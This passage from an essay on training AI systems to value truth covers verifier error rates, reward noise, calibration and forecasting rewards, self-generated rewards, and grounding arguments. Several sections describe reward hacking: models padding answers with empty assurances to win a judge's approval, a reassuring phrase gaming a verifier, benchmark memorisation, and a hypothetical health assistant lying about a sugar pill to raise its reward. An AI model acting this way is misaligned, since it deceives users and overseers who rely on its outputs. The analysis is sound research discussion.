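Proof checkers are the most reliable of these, but someone has to translate the claim into formal language first. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator's definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number, the formal statement becomes trivial to prove, and the checker will correctly accept a proof.

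Many results never get a formal proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check those arguments themselves, and even when there is a formal proof, they have to check that the theorem in Lean matches the claim in the manuscript.

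Agreement with a source is a much weaker standard. LatGPT's claim that the Earth stands still would pass a retrieval check against church texts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) rewarded a model both for correct answers and for answers that the accompanying passage supported. When tested on passages that contradict well-known facts, the model followed the passage 70.4% of the time, compared with 61.8% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. This is useful for summarising documents, but it makes the model's accuracy depend on the documents' accuracy.

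Judge models can assess almost any answer, including answers in philosophy, but the judges themselves also have to be assessed. Forethought calls this a regress problem. If AI systems judge the systems that come after them, subtle errors in the early systems might shrink or compound over time.

### How much an acceptance is worth

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and 100 of 1,000 answers are correct. The verifier accepts 95 of the correct answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 95 of the 140 accepted answers, or 68%, are correct.

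On harder questions, the model might get only 10 of 1,000 answers right. The same verifier, with the same error rates, would accept on average 9.5 of these and 49.5 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 16% of the accepted answers would be correct. To raise that share to 90%, the verifier would have to accept only about one in a thousand wrong answers.

A second verifier with the same error rates would raise the share from 16% to 78% if its errors were independent of the first one's. If it made the same mistakes, the share would stay at 16%. Independent errors are hard to get from judge models trained on much the same text.

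These figures matter most to someone who wants to rely on a single accepted answer. Training can work with a less reliable verifier, because it needs only to make correct answers more frequent than wrong ones over many attempts. If an answer has probability a of being correct, the verifier accepts it with probability

0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.90a.

The average reward rises with an answer's chance of being correct. An answer with a 30% chance earns 0.32 on average, and one with a 20% chance earns 0.23. Random verifier errors therefore weaken the reward signal without changing which answer earns the most.

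That conclusion holds only if the verifier's errors are unrelated to anything the model can control. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every answer containing a certain reassuring phrase, and that all the wrong answers it accepts contain that phrase. A model that always includes the phrase scores 1, even if its answers are wrong, while a model that always answers correctly without the phrase scores 0.95. The verifier's error rate was only 5% on the original answers, but training will make the phrase more common until the error rate is much higher.

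### Random errors and shared errors

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured this difference in a language model trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Each update adds up the changes from a batch of questions and applies the total to the whole model.

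If r is the correct reward, 1 or 0, and a random error reverses it with probability ε, the expected reward is

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

GRPO subtracts the average reward for the question, which removes the constant ε. The expected update therefore keeps its direction, but its size is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. For example, reversing 30% of the rewards leaves the expected update at 40% of its original size.

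Wilson and colleagues compared this with errors that follow a rule. They reversed the same share of rewards by length, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct. The table gives the cosine between the resulting update and the one from correct labels. The cosine is 1 when the two updates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they conflict. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

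| Rewards reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors on different questions push the model in different directions and largely cancel. Quadrupling the batch roughly quadruples the part of the update that the questions share but only doubles the part due to random errors. Errors that follow a rule all push the model the same way, so their effect grows as fast as the correct signal and a larger batch doesn't help.

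Real verifiers make errors of this second kind too. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which models repair faults in real software and automatic tests check the repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembered the original repair could pass a test that rejected other correct repairs, so training on such tests could reward memory over skill.

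### Rewarding confidence as well as correctness

A verifier that accepts or rejects answers can also train a model to state how sure it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested its combined reward (a point for correctness minus the Brier penalty) on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using mathematics problems and questions with supporting passages. For the latter, the researchers sometimes removed one or both of the relevant passages so that the model lacked the evidence it needed.

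To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Task | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with passages | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Questions with passages | Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 |

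The combined reward made the model's confidence far more informative with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty barely helped, reducing its error on the first task only to 0.34. A separate model trained to predict which answers were correct did nearly as well as the combined reward, with errors of 0.07 and 0.10. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from training on known answers, whichever model is trained. The model trained on passages had an average calibration error of 0.21 on six other sets of questions, so its confidence was much less reliable outside the task it was trained on.

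*Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that rewarding correctness and calibration together works with the Brier score but can fail with the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no upper limit. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being correct, giving it with 50% confidence earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 under the logarithmic score. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving that instead.

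### Learning from events

Forecasting lets a trainer verify answers to questions that nobody could answer when they were asked. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to give the probability of an event, with the negative Brier score as its reward. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), this kind of training improves the Brier score by 5–10%.

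The model must not already know the outcomes of the events it forecasts. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that questions about past events may appear in a model's original training data, which would let it recall the answers instead of predicting them. One solution is to wait for new events. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes agents that forecast live events and learn from the outcomes day by day.

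Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, avoided most of the waiting by having a model forecast events from the recent past. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, all of which came after the model's release. For each event, the model searched news published up to a given date and gave a probability to every possible outcome. It did this for several dates, so one outcome could be used to score several forecasts.

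On later events, the model's favourite outcome happened on 50.5% of questions, up from 41.6% before training. Its Brier score, here the sum of the squared errors over all the options, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every option the same probability would score 0.771, only slightly worse than the model before training. On a logarithmic score, the market's own forecasts remained better than the model's, but training closed 45% of the gap.

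The improvement might have come from finding better evidence or from making better use of it. To separate these, Ye and colleagues gave several readers the articles found by the original model and by the trained model, and the readers made forecasts without searching further. The trained model's articles improved the readers' Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and original models read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. It kept more than half of that advantage (0.035) when both models saw only the question, so the largest gain came from choosing better probabilities even without evidence. Making better use of the articles added about 0.025, and finding better articles added less.

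Training on several dates per event also helped. The model trained this way had a Brier score of 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a model trained on one date per event. The difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome. This method makes better use of a scarce verifier, but it can't supply outcomes for events decades away or for questions that no event will settle.

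The training algorithm can also break a proper scoring rule's guarantee. GRPO usually divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model's forecasts cluster around 0.7. A small change in the forecast then changes the Brier penalty by about 0.6 times as much if the event happens and 1.4 times as much if it doesn't. The rewards therefore vary more when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by their standard deviation shrinks the correction more in that case.

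Ye and colleagues show that, with many forecasts per question, training pushes forecasts toward probabilities proportional to each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of its scores. In this example the ratio is 0.7/0.6 to 0.3/1.4, or about 5.4 to 1, which raises the target from 70% to 84%. As the forecasts approach 84%, the target rises further.

In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme and worsened the Brier score, while the share of correct favourites hardly changed. Leaving it out solved the problem. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* also warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% when outcome-based training goes on for too long, a problem that a trainer who looked only at accuracy would miss.

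### Using a majority vote as the verifier

When no outside check exists, a trainer can build a substitute from the model itself. The most common one is a majority vote. The model answers a question several times, and the trainer rewards the answers that match the most frequent one.

He, Zuo and colleagues proved that, for a single question, repeated training of this kind makes the model certain of whichever answer it favoured at the start. Their analysis penalises moving away from the current model, with weight β, and a complete update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose a wrong answer starts with a probability of 40%, the correct one starts with 30% and other answers share the rest. With β = 1, one complete update raises the wrong answer to 64% and lowers the correct one to 18%. A second raises the wrong answer to 83% and lowers the correct one to 8%. Actual training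 takes smaller steps in the same direction. The theorem assumes that the majority answer doesn't change during training, which is more likely when each vote uses many answers.

Using the model's own confidence as the reward works similarly. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, and rewarded confident answers. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. In the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

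If this were all that happened, votes could never teach a model to solve a problem that it usually gets wrong. But training on one question also changes the model's answers to others. Wilson and colleagues found that in an ordinary batch, each question accounts for less than 1% of the change in its own answers. They looked at 76 questions on which the majority was wrong, and for 82% of them, the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely. The wrong votes mostly had unrelated causes, so their effects cancelled out, like the random errors described earlier. Across the five models they tested, the expected update from votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within measurement error.

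However, one kind of training produced better models than the other. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 steps and tested it on 500 mathematics problems that were not used in the training.

| Gain in accuracy over the base model | Trained on votes | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Majority of 64 answers | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

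Training on votes achieved about 90% of the gain from training on correct answers when measured on single answers, but only about a quarter when measured on the majority of 64 answers. The model mostly learned to give, on its first attempt, the answer it would previously have reached by voting. This is useful because generating one answer takes much less compute than generating 64, but the base model could already produce most of those answers.

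There was some improvement beyond this. Of the 66 hardest problems on which the original majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training on votes, about three times the number expected from chance variation between samples. But all of these training runs used a Qwen model, and Wilson and colleagues point out that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

Results for other models and subjects are less encouraging. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports stable performance in only one combination, a Qwen model already specialised in mathematics and trained on votes. The same model collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for confidence. With either reward, a small general Qwen model collapsed on science questions and a small Llama model got worse at mathematics.

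### How training collapses into agreement

He, Zuo and colleagues found that with every self-generated reward they tried, accuracy rose at first, sometimes as fast as it did when the reward was based on correct answers. Then it fell while the reward kept rising. Adjusting the training settings only delayed this collapse, which came after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

The form of the collapse depended on the reward. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote shorter and shorter answers, because each added word lowers that probability. When the reward was average certainty per word, the model repeated itself, because repeated words are easy to predict. When the reward was based on votes, the decline was more gradual.

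*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides evidence that wrong votes cause the decline. The votes became less accurate before performance dropped sharply, so each round of training made the next round's labels worse. Excluding the questions with wrong majorities stabilised the training, but this requires knowing which majorities are wrong. *Dual Consensus* (2026) adds that late in training the correct answer may appear only among the minority answers.

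He, Zuo and colleagues found that, for the same number of training steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. In one experiment with 32 questions, nearly all the majority answers were wrong, yet the model still improved on other mathematics tests. The researchers suggest that with so few questions the model memorises individual answers without changing its general behaviour much.

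*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation. When there are N questions, each gets only 1/N of the training, so the model takes longer to settle on a separate answer to each. A general tendency, such as a preference for a particular number, gets reward from all the questions at once, so its growth rate doesn't depend on N. The more questions there are, the longer this tendency has to grow before the separate answers become fixed.

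Ding works this out for yes-or-no questions with three votes each, where the model initially prefers yes on half of them and no on the other half. If the model gives its preferred answer with probability p, training pushes it further towards that answer with a strength of

F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is largest, at 0.096, when p is about 0.79. Below that point, a small shared push towards yes or no reinforces itself. Collapse into a single answer occurs when the number of questions exceeds roughly

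N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[0.096/F(p)]),

where δ is the size of the random bias that starts the process and λ measures how strongly the general tendency affects each question. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, a model that starts at p = 0.62 can handle about 870 questions. One that starts at 0.75 can handle nearly 18,000. Confidence protects the model from collapsing into one answer, whether or not the confidence is justified.

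In a small neural network, Ding prevented collapse by removing the shared tendency and caused it again by restoring the tendency, which supports the proposed cause. But predictions of which networks would collapse, based on their state before training, were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time. Rewarding variety across questions stopped the model from giving the same answer to everything, but the instability moved to another shared pattern and accuracy still suffered.

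Ding's account is compatible with the finding that wrong votes cancel, because the two concern different lengths of training. Wilson and colleagues measured early updates, and even over nine successive steps the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A small shared error that is harmless in one update can dominate after hundreds.

### Asking a model whether an answer is correct

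Voting can't distinguish a common mistake from a correct answer, but a model that examines the reasoning might. Rentschler and Roberts had a model solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, then showed an evaluator each solution and asked "Is the answer correct?". The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the model being trained.

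Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the correct answers. The steep rise early in training suggests that the model already had much of the ability, though the researchers did not test this directly. When they used other models as evaluators, the choice of evaluator mattered less than the choice of model to train, which they take as a sign that checking these solutions is easier than producing them.

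An evaluator can also check how a model reached its answer, which an answer key can't do. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer with every training problem, then replaced it with a random one in the test. Models rewarded for correct answers had learned to justify whatever answer they were given. A model rewarded for reasoning that led logically from the question to an answer ignored the random answer and was right more than 80% of the time.

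With longer training, the main experiment failed in the same way as voting. The reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply. As in the earlier example, the solutions filled up with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model learned to produce kinds of wrong answers that most of the evaluators accepted.

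He, Zuo and colleagues had more success on puzzles whose solution is an arithmetic expression with a given value. The model judged its own solutions. Its verdicts became less accurate at first but later recovered, and its solutions kept improving. Checking such an expression requires only a little arithmetic, so this is close to the best case for a judge model. Even then, the verdicts' accuracy settled only somewhere above 50%.

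A small number of correct answers largely prevented the collapse on GSM8K. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few known answers were enough. Suppose an honest, correct solution gets a "Yes" probability of 0.95, which gives a reward of −0.05. A wrong solution with empty assurances gets 0.99 when the evaluator doesn't know the answer, for a higher reward of −0.01, but only 0.001 when it does, for a reward of −6.9. If the evaluator knows the answer to 1% of problems, the wrong solutions average −0.08, which is worse than the honest ones. If the reward were the probability itself, the wrong solutions would average 0.98 and beat the honest solutions' 0.95. A rare check can therefore deter cheating if the penalty for failing it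 is large enough and the model can't tell which answers the evaluator knows. On GSM8K, the known answers came from the same set of school problems as the rest, but the trainer may have no comparable answers for an open question in philosophy.

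## The view that truth requires contact with the world beyond text

The last of the five views holds that a system cannot come to value truth unless something outside the text can prove it wrong. On this view, relabeling text or holding votes and debates over it is not enough. Forecasts provide the necessary kind of check, because events can prove a forecast wrong even when a model, its copies and its raters all agree with it.

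Arguments for this view often combine three separate claims:

- A system that learns words only from other words does not mean anything by them.
- Text alone contains too little evidence to settle what is true.
- If a system has no goal and gets no feedback from the world, nothing makes its answers right or wrong for it.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. A scholar locked in a library knows what her words mean but may lack the evidence to establish when something happened. A chess program has a clear standard, since every game has a result, but it makes no statements.

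### Whether words learned from text mean anything

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad introduced the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a system's symbols can mean something to the system itself. His example was trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every word leads only to more words. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) reports his argument that some symbols must get their meaning from a relation to the outside world. Otherwise, he argues, their meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", like that of the words in a book, which mean something only to readers.

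According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad proposed that the senses ground a basic set of symbols and that speakers can build the rest by combining them, so not every word needs its own contact with the world. Someone who knows bears and the colour white by sight can learn what a polar bear is from a definition. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a discussion with GPT-4, Harnad calls sensory learning direct grounding and learning from words indirect grounding. A model trained only on text has definitions but no grounded set of basic words to start from.

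Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this argument to language models. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intent concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form therefore cannot learn meaning.

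In their illustration, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting what one castaway will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying itself. It can keep up small talk. When a castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can answer acceptably with "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that reply. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

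Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, one of the large models of the time, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" That evidence is now outdated, because newer models often give plausible answers to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observed in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They changed the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. The remaining claim is that the replies would be meaningless even if they were always useful.

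Even if that claim is right, little follows from it about truth. Bender and Koller themselves warn against confusing what speakers intend with the facts, since speakers can be mistaken or lying. Even an octopus that learned exactly what both castaways meant would inherit their mistakes. Besides, meaningless words can't be false, so LatGPT's statement that the Earth stands still can be false only if its words are about the Earth.

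### Reference through causal history

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the words of some language models are about things in the world. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, among them links from words to sensory representations, to other words and to databases. Only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because it connects a representation to the thing it is about, while the others connect representations to more representations. They add that indefinitely many networks of representations could be coherent, so something besides coherence has to explain why a network fits our world. The same worry applies to using coherence as a guide to truth.

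Their account of reference draws on two conditions from the philosophy of mind. The first, a causal condition, is that a representation must carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke does about fire. But smoke can't be mistaken about fire, so the second condition is that learning or selection must have given the representation a function it can fail to perform. For example, nerve cells that evolved to detect edges misrepresent the scene when they fire and there is no edge.

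Language models can meet the causal condition through testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because what they heard traces back through other speakers to someone who worked with it. A model trained on human writing is connected to uranium in the same way.

The condition about history is harder to meet, because predicting the next token is a task within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on human ratings can supply a standard outside language. When raters reward truthfulness, the model's success depends on how the world is, so the model acquires the function of producing factually correct statements.

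Their account does not favour systems that process images or control robots. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, fails the condition because its training gives it no function that concerns the world. In SayCan, a robot system, a language model breaks instructions into steps for the robot, but it doesn't learn from whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's body does not ground the model's words.

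The weak point is that the raters' marks might instead produce an evaluation simulator, whose function is to match the raters' beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that reference doesn't require accuracy, since prey animals represent predators even though they often mistake harmless things for them. But then a model could refer to the Earth and be wrong about it nearly every time. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models have any conception of truth. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

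### Two worlds with the same text

The claim about evidence doesn't depend on any theory of meaning. It rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Two possible worlds can differ in some fact and still contain exactly the same text.
2. A learner that gets only text would receive the same training in both worlds.
3. The training would therefore produce the same answer in both, apart from random differences that have nothing to do with the fact.
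4. So if the learner's answer is to depend on the fact, it needs another source.

Suppose that an earthquake struck a coastal town on 2 March 1871. The town clerk wrote 3 March by mistake, and every later newspaper, history and plaque repeated his error. In another possible world, the earthquake struck on 3 March, the clerk recorded it correctly, and the later texts repeated the correct date. The texts are identical in both worlds, so a model trained on them will give the date as 3 March in both. Its belief fails Nozick's sensitivity condition, since it would be the same whether or not it was true. However, a tide gauge across the bay recorded the resulting wave on a roll of paper that nobody has read since, and the roll is different in the two worlds.

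A calculation shows how much the roll is worth. Suppose that only these two dates are possible, that the clerk had a 5% chance of writing the wrong one, and that the gauge had a 1% chance of showing the wrong one. From the documents alone, the probability of 3 March is 0.95, and a thousand more copies leave it there. If someone unrolls the paper and it shows 2 March, the probability of that date becomes

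(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.84.

A model could reasonably give 3 March a probability of 95% before anyone read the roll. If it did the same for many dates recorded by equally careful clerks, it would be right about 95% of the time, which would make it well calibrated. The argument shows that text can't make the model's answer depend on this particular fact, but it doesn't follow that answers based on text are generally unreliable.

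### How far the argument reaches

Two worlds that differ in a fact contain the same text less often than the example suggests, because facts about the world affect what people write. If water boiled at a different temperature, cookbooks, laboratory manuals and engineering tables would all be different. Even the earthquake would probably have left other traces, such as a ship's log or a letter dated 2 March that mentions the damage.

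Some of these traces are subtle. In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 a few colour words with the numerical codes computers use for them. GPT-3 then produced good codes for other colour words, although it had learned only from text. The way people write about colours apparently preserves much of how colours relate to one another. Two different possible worlds are most likely to produce the same text when all the documents go back to a single source, or when nobody has observed the facts on which the worlds differ.

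Text also contains measurements. Once an archivist types up the gauge's readings, the text in the two worlds differs, and a model could learn the right date without a sensor. Bengio and colleagues rely on such measurements when they use verified facts to work out which sources to trust.

The argument does not apply to mathematics. A theorem that follows from its axioms does so in every possible world, so the same text cannot go with a different answer in another world. A model can check a proof, or trace a program line by line, using text alone.

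Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on Java code, without seeing what the programs do, could not learn to run them. But they concede that public code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner able to recognise these tests would have "partial grounding". A unit test is itself text, so some of the grounding Bender and Koller ask for can come from text.

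The assumption that a learner gets only text fits base models better than the assistants people use, which are also trained on ratings from people who can observe the world. A rater who had read the gauge's roll would mark 2 March as correct. Still, it is hard to dispute that identical training would produce identical answers. A model that had learned to distrust clerks might correctly say 2 March, but it would give the same answer in the world where the clerk was right.

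A similar argument applies to every learner, because a learner can tell two worlds apart only if they produce different data. For example, a gauge whose clock is a day behind would give the same reading for an earthquake on 3 March as an accurate gauge would give for one on 2 March.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an imaginary device, the sensorigraph, that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A model trained to predict these recordings would have far more information than a language model, including more about how actions affect things. But like a language model, it would learn from data that came from people's interactions with the world, not its own. They conclude that the two models differ only in degree.

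People also depend on others for most of what they believe. Nobody remembers being born, so everyone's belief about their own birthday rests on testimony, but we don't conclude that people can't value truth. A defender of this view can answer that people check some of what they hear and so learn whom to trust. This is a good answer, but a person can also learn from checks that others made and wrote down. The answer therefore shows only that a community needs contact with the world, not that each of its members does.

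### What makes an answer right for a learner

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, objects to text for a different reason. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that language models mimic people who have a model of the world, which is not the same as having one. In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and they get no feedback on whether they said the right thing: "There's no ground truth." In reinforcement learning, he said, "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward".

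Patel objected that predicting the next token is a prediction, and that training updates the model when the actual token is surprising. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, whereas a real prediction would be about what the world does in response. He also didn't consider next-token prediction a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them.

Patel's objection seems right about training. When a model is trained to predict the next token in a weather log, the correct token may depend on whether it rained, and then the model's loss does too. Sutton's point is stronger after training, because a model with fixed parameters learns nothing lasting from its failures.

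Sutton's alternative has two standards, reward and prediction, and only prediction concerns truth. He told Patel, "The reward function is arbitrary." In chess the reward is winning, and for a squirrel it might be getting nuts. Such a reward can make an action right for an agent without making any statement true. In his view, an agent's knowledge is about its own stream of experience, including what will happen if it acts in a certain way, so it can test its predictions against what happens next.

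That is a standard of truth, but it covers only claims that lead to predictions. It covers claims about the date of the earthquake, because anyone who unrolls the paper will see the wave on one day or the other. It doesn't cover answers to a philosophical question if no future experience would bear on them.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) turns these ideas into a proposal for training. David Silver helped create AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He and Sutton object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an agent's proposal without seeing its consequences, because an agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters underestimate. They would instead use "grounded rewards", signals that come from the environment, such as a user's heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, or carbon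 dioxide measurements for a system meant to reduce global warming.

Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To move beyond each way of thinking, people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and observe the results. LatGPT gets no such feedback, and Silver and Sutton write that an agent without it will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

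The history supports them only in part. Somebody had to observe the planets, but someone else could explain the observations. Johannes Kepler relied largely on Tycho Brahe's records to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse, and a language model could read those records too.

Sutton and Silver also seem to differ about mathematics. When Patel mentioned the success of language models at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it is computational, while the empirical world has to be learned. But *Welcome to the Era of Experience* presents a mathematical system, AlphaProof, as an early example of learning from experience. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. If that counts as experience, experience doesn't have to involve the physical world, and the view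 that truth requires contact with the world beyond text comes close to the view that accuracy needs verifiers.

Silver has since started a laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a system that discovers everything through its own experience. According to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement from the investment firm Sequoia, the system will use no pre-training. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, which has a similar aim, though he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

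### What tools, sensors and action add

In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that since 2023 language models have become more multimodal and are more often part of systems that use tools. Not every tool gives a model the kind of contact that the two-worlds argument requires. A web search finds more text, which helps only if some of it originally came from a different source. Running a program produces a result that nobody had to write down beforehand. A sensor, like the tide gauge, can distinguish between worlds that have all the same text.

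Acting on the world can show which of two explanations is right when both fit what a passive observer sees. Suppose half the population takes a supplement, and 60% of those who take it sleep well, compared with 40% of those who don't. The supplement may cause the difference, or it may do nothing and good sleepers may be more likely to take it. Records of who takes the supplement and how they sleep would look the same in both cases. If an experimenter decides at random who takes it, the figures stay at 60% and 40% in the first case but become 50% for both groups in the second. Other people's experiments can settle the question too, if someone has run the right one and published it.

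None of this guarantees the truth, because instruments also give wrong readings. As with written sources, a second instrument adds nothing if it always shares the first one's errors, as when someone sets two clocks by the same faulty signal.

A reward from the world can also reinforce false statements, even when every instrument works. Suppose a health assistant earns reward when its user sleeps longer. It tells him that a sugar pill is a powerful sleeping drug. He believes it, relaxes and sleeps an extra hour. His wristband measures his sleep correctly and the reward goes up, so training makes the false statement more likely. Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals includes likes, sales and profit, all of which an agent can increase by telling people what they want to hear.

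Silver and Sutton propose to let users' feedback adjust the reward over time, as people revise the goals they set for one another when they notice someone gaming them. They accept that this gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment". It also makes human judgment the final standard again, and users who don't realize they have been misled, like the man with the sugar pill, won't complain.

Rewarding accurate predictions instead of results removes this incentive. If the assistant had to forecast how long the user would sleep with and without the pill, and were rewarded only for accuracy, it would gain nothing by praising the pill, as long as its forecasts did not affect his sleep. Training on the outcomes of forecasts already works this way. But the assistant would learn to predict what the wristband records, which may differ from how well the user sleeps. Outcomes also take time to observe.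 Silver and Sutton point out, for example, that a new drug still needs lengthy real-world trials.

### The strongest version of the claim

A narrower version of the claim about evidence is defensible. A system's answer to an empirical question can track the fact only if the system's data contains a trace of an observation whose result depended on that fact. The observer can be a person, an instrument or the system itself, and the trace can be a sentence. This version does not require the system to have a body, a goal or any particular kind of understanding.

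On this version, text can be enough to answer questions whose answers follow from what people have already recorded, even if nobody has noticed those answers yet. It is not enough to establish the date on the unread roll. Consistency searches, debate and relabelling can't supply that date, so the best a model trained on text can do is report its uncertainty. A system that can run experiments has an advantage on scientific questions that need new evidence, because it can look for an observation on which the competing answers disagree. Contact with the world doesn't help with questions that no observation bears on, which may include some in philosophy.

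The data must contain some trace of what happened, and the model must also give that trace the right weight. If an archivist publishes the tide gauge's reading, the correct date may appear once among a thousand copies of the clerk's mistake, and a model trained to predict all of these documents is still likely to write 3 March.

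## Does text by itself favour true statements over false ones?

A model trained only to predict text will write the tide gauge's date instead of the clerk's only if something in the text makes the true date easier to predict. There are two reasons to think true statements often have this advantage.

One reason text might favour true statements is that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose a training text contains 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. The rules of mathematics produce all the correct answers, so a model that has learned the rules doesn't need to store the answers. If the wrong answers are unrelated slips, each equally likely to take any of 12 forms, no rule produces them, and the model has to store which slip occurred. That takes log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits per problem, or about 18,000 bits in total. A model with limited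 capacity might therefore learn the mathematics and not the slips. Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they expect facts to give the most compact explanation of what people write. But if all the wrong answers follow one mistaken rule, that rule may take no more bits to store than the correct one.

The other reason is that some sources are more reliable than others, so recognising the kind of source helps a model predict the next claim. If a web page makes one false medical claim after another, for example, a model that recognises this pattern can better predict what the page will claim next.

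### Misconceptions that many people repeat

An early experiment suggested that getting better at predicting text could make a model less truthful. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The questions were meant to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. A model that predicts text better should make fewer ordinary mistakes, such as multiplication errors, but produce more imitative falsehoods.

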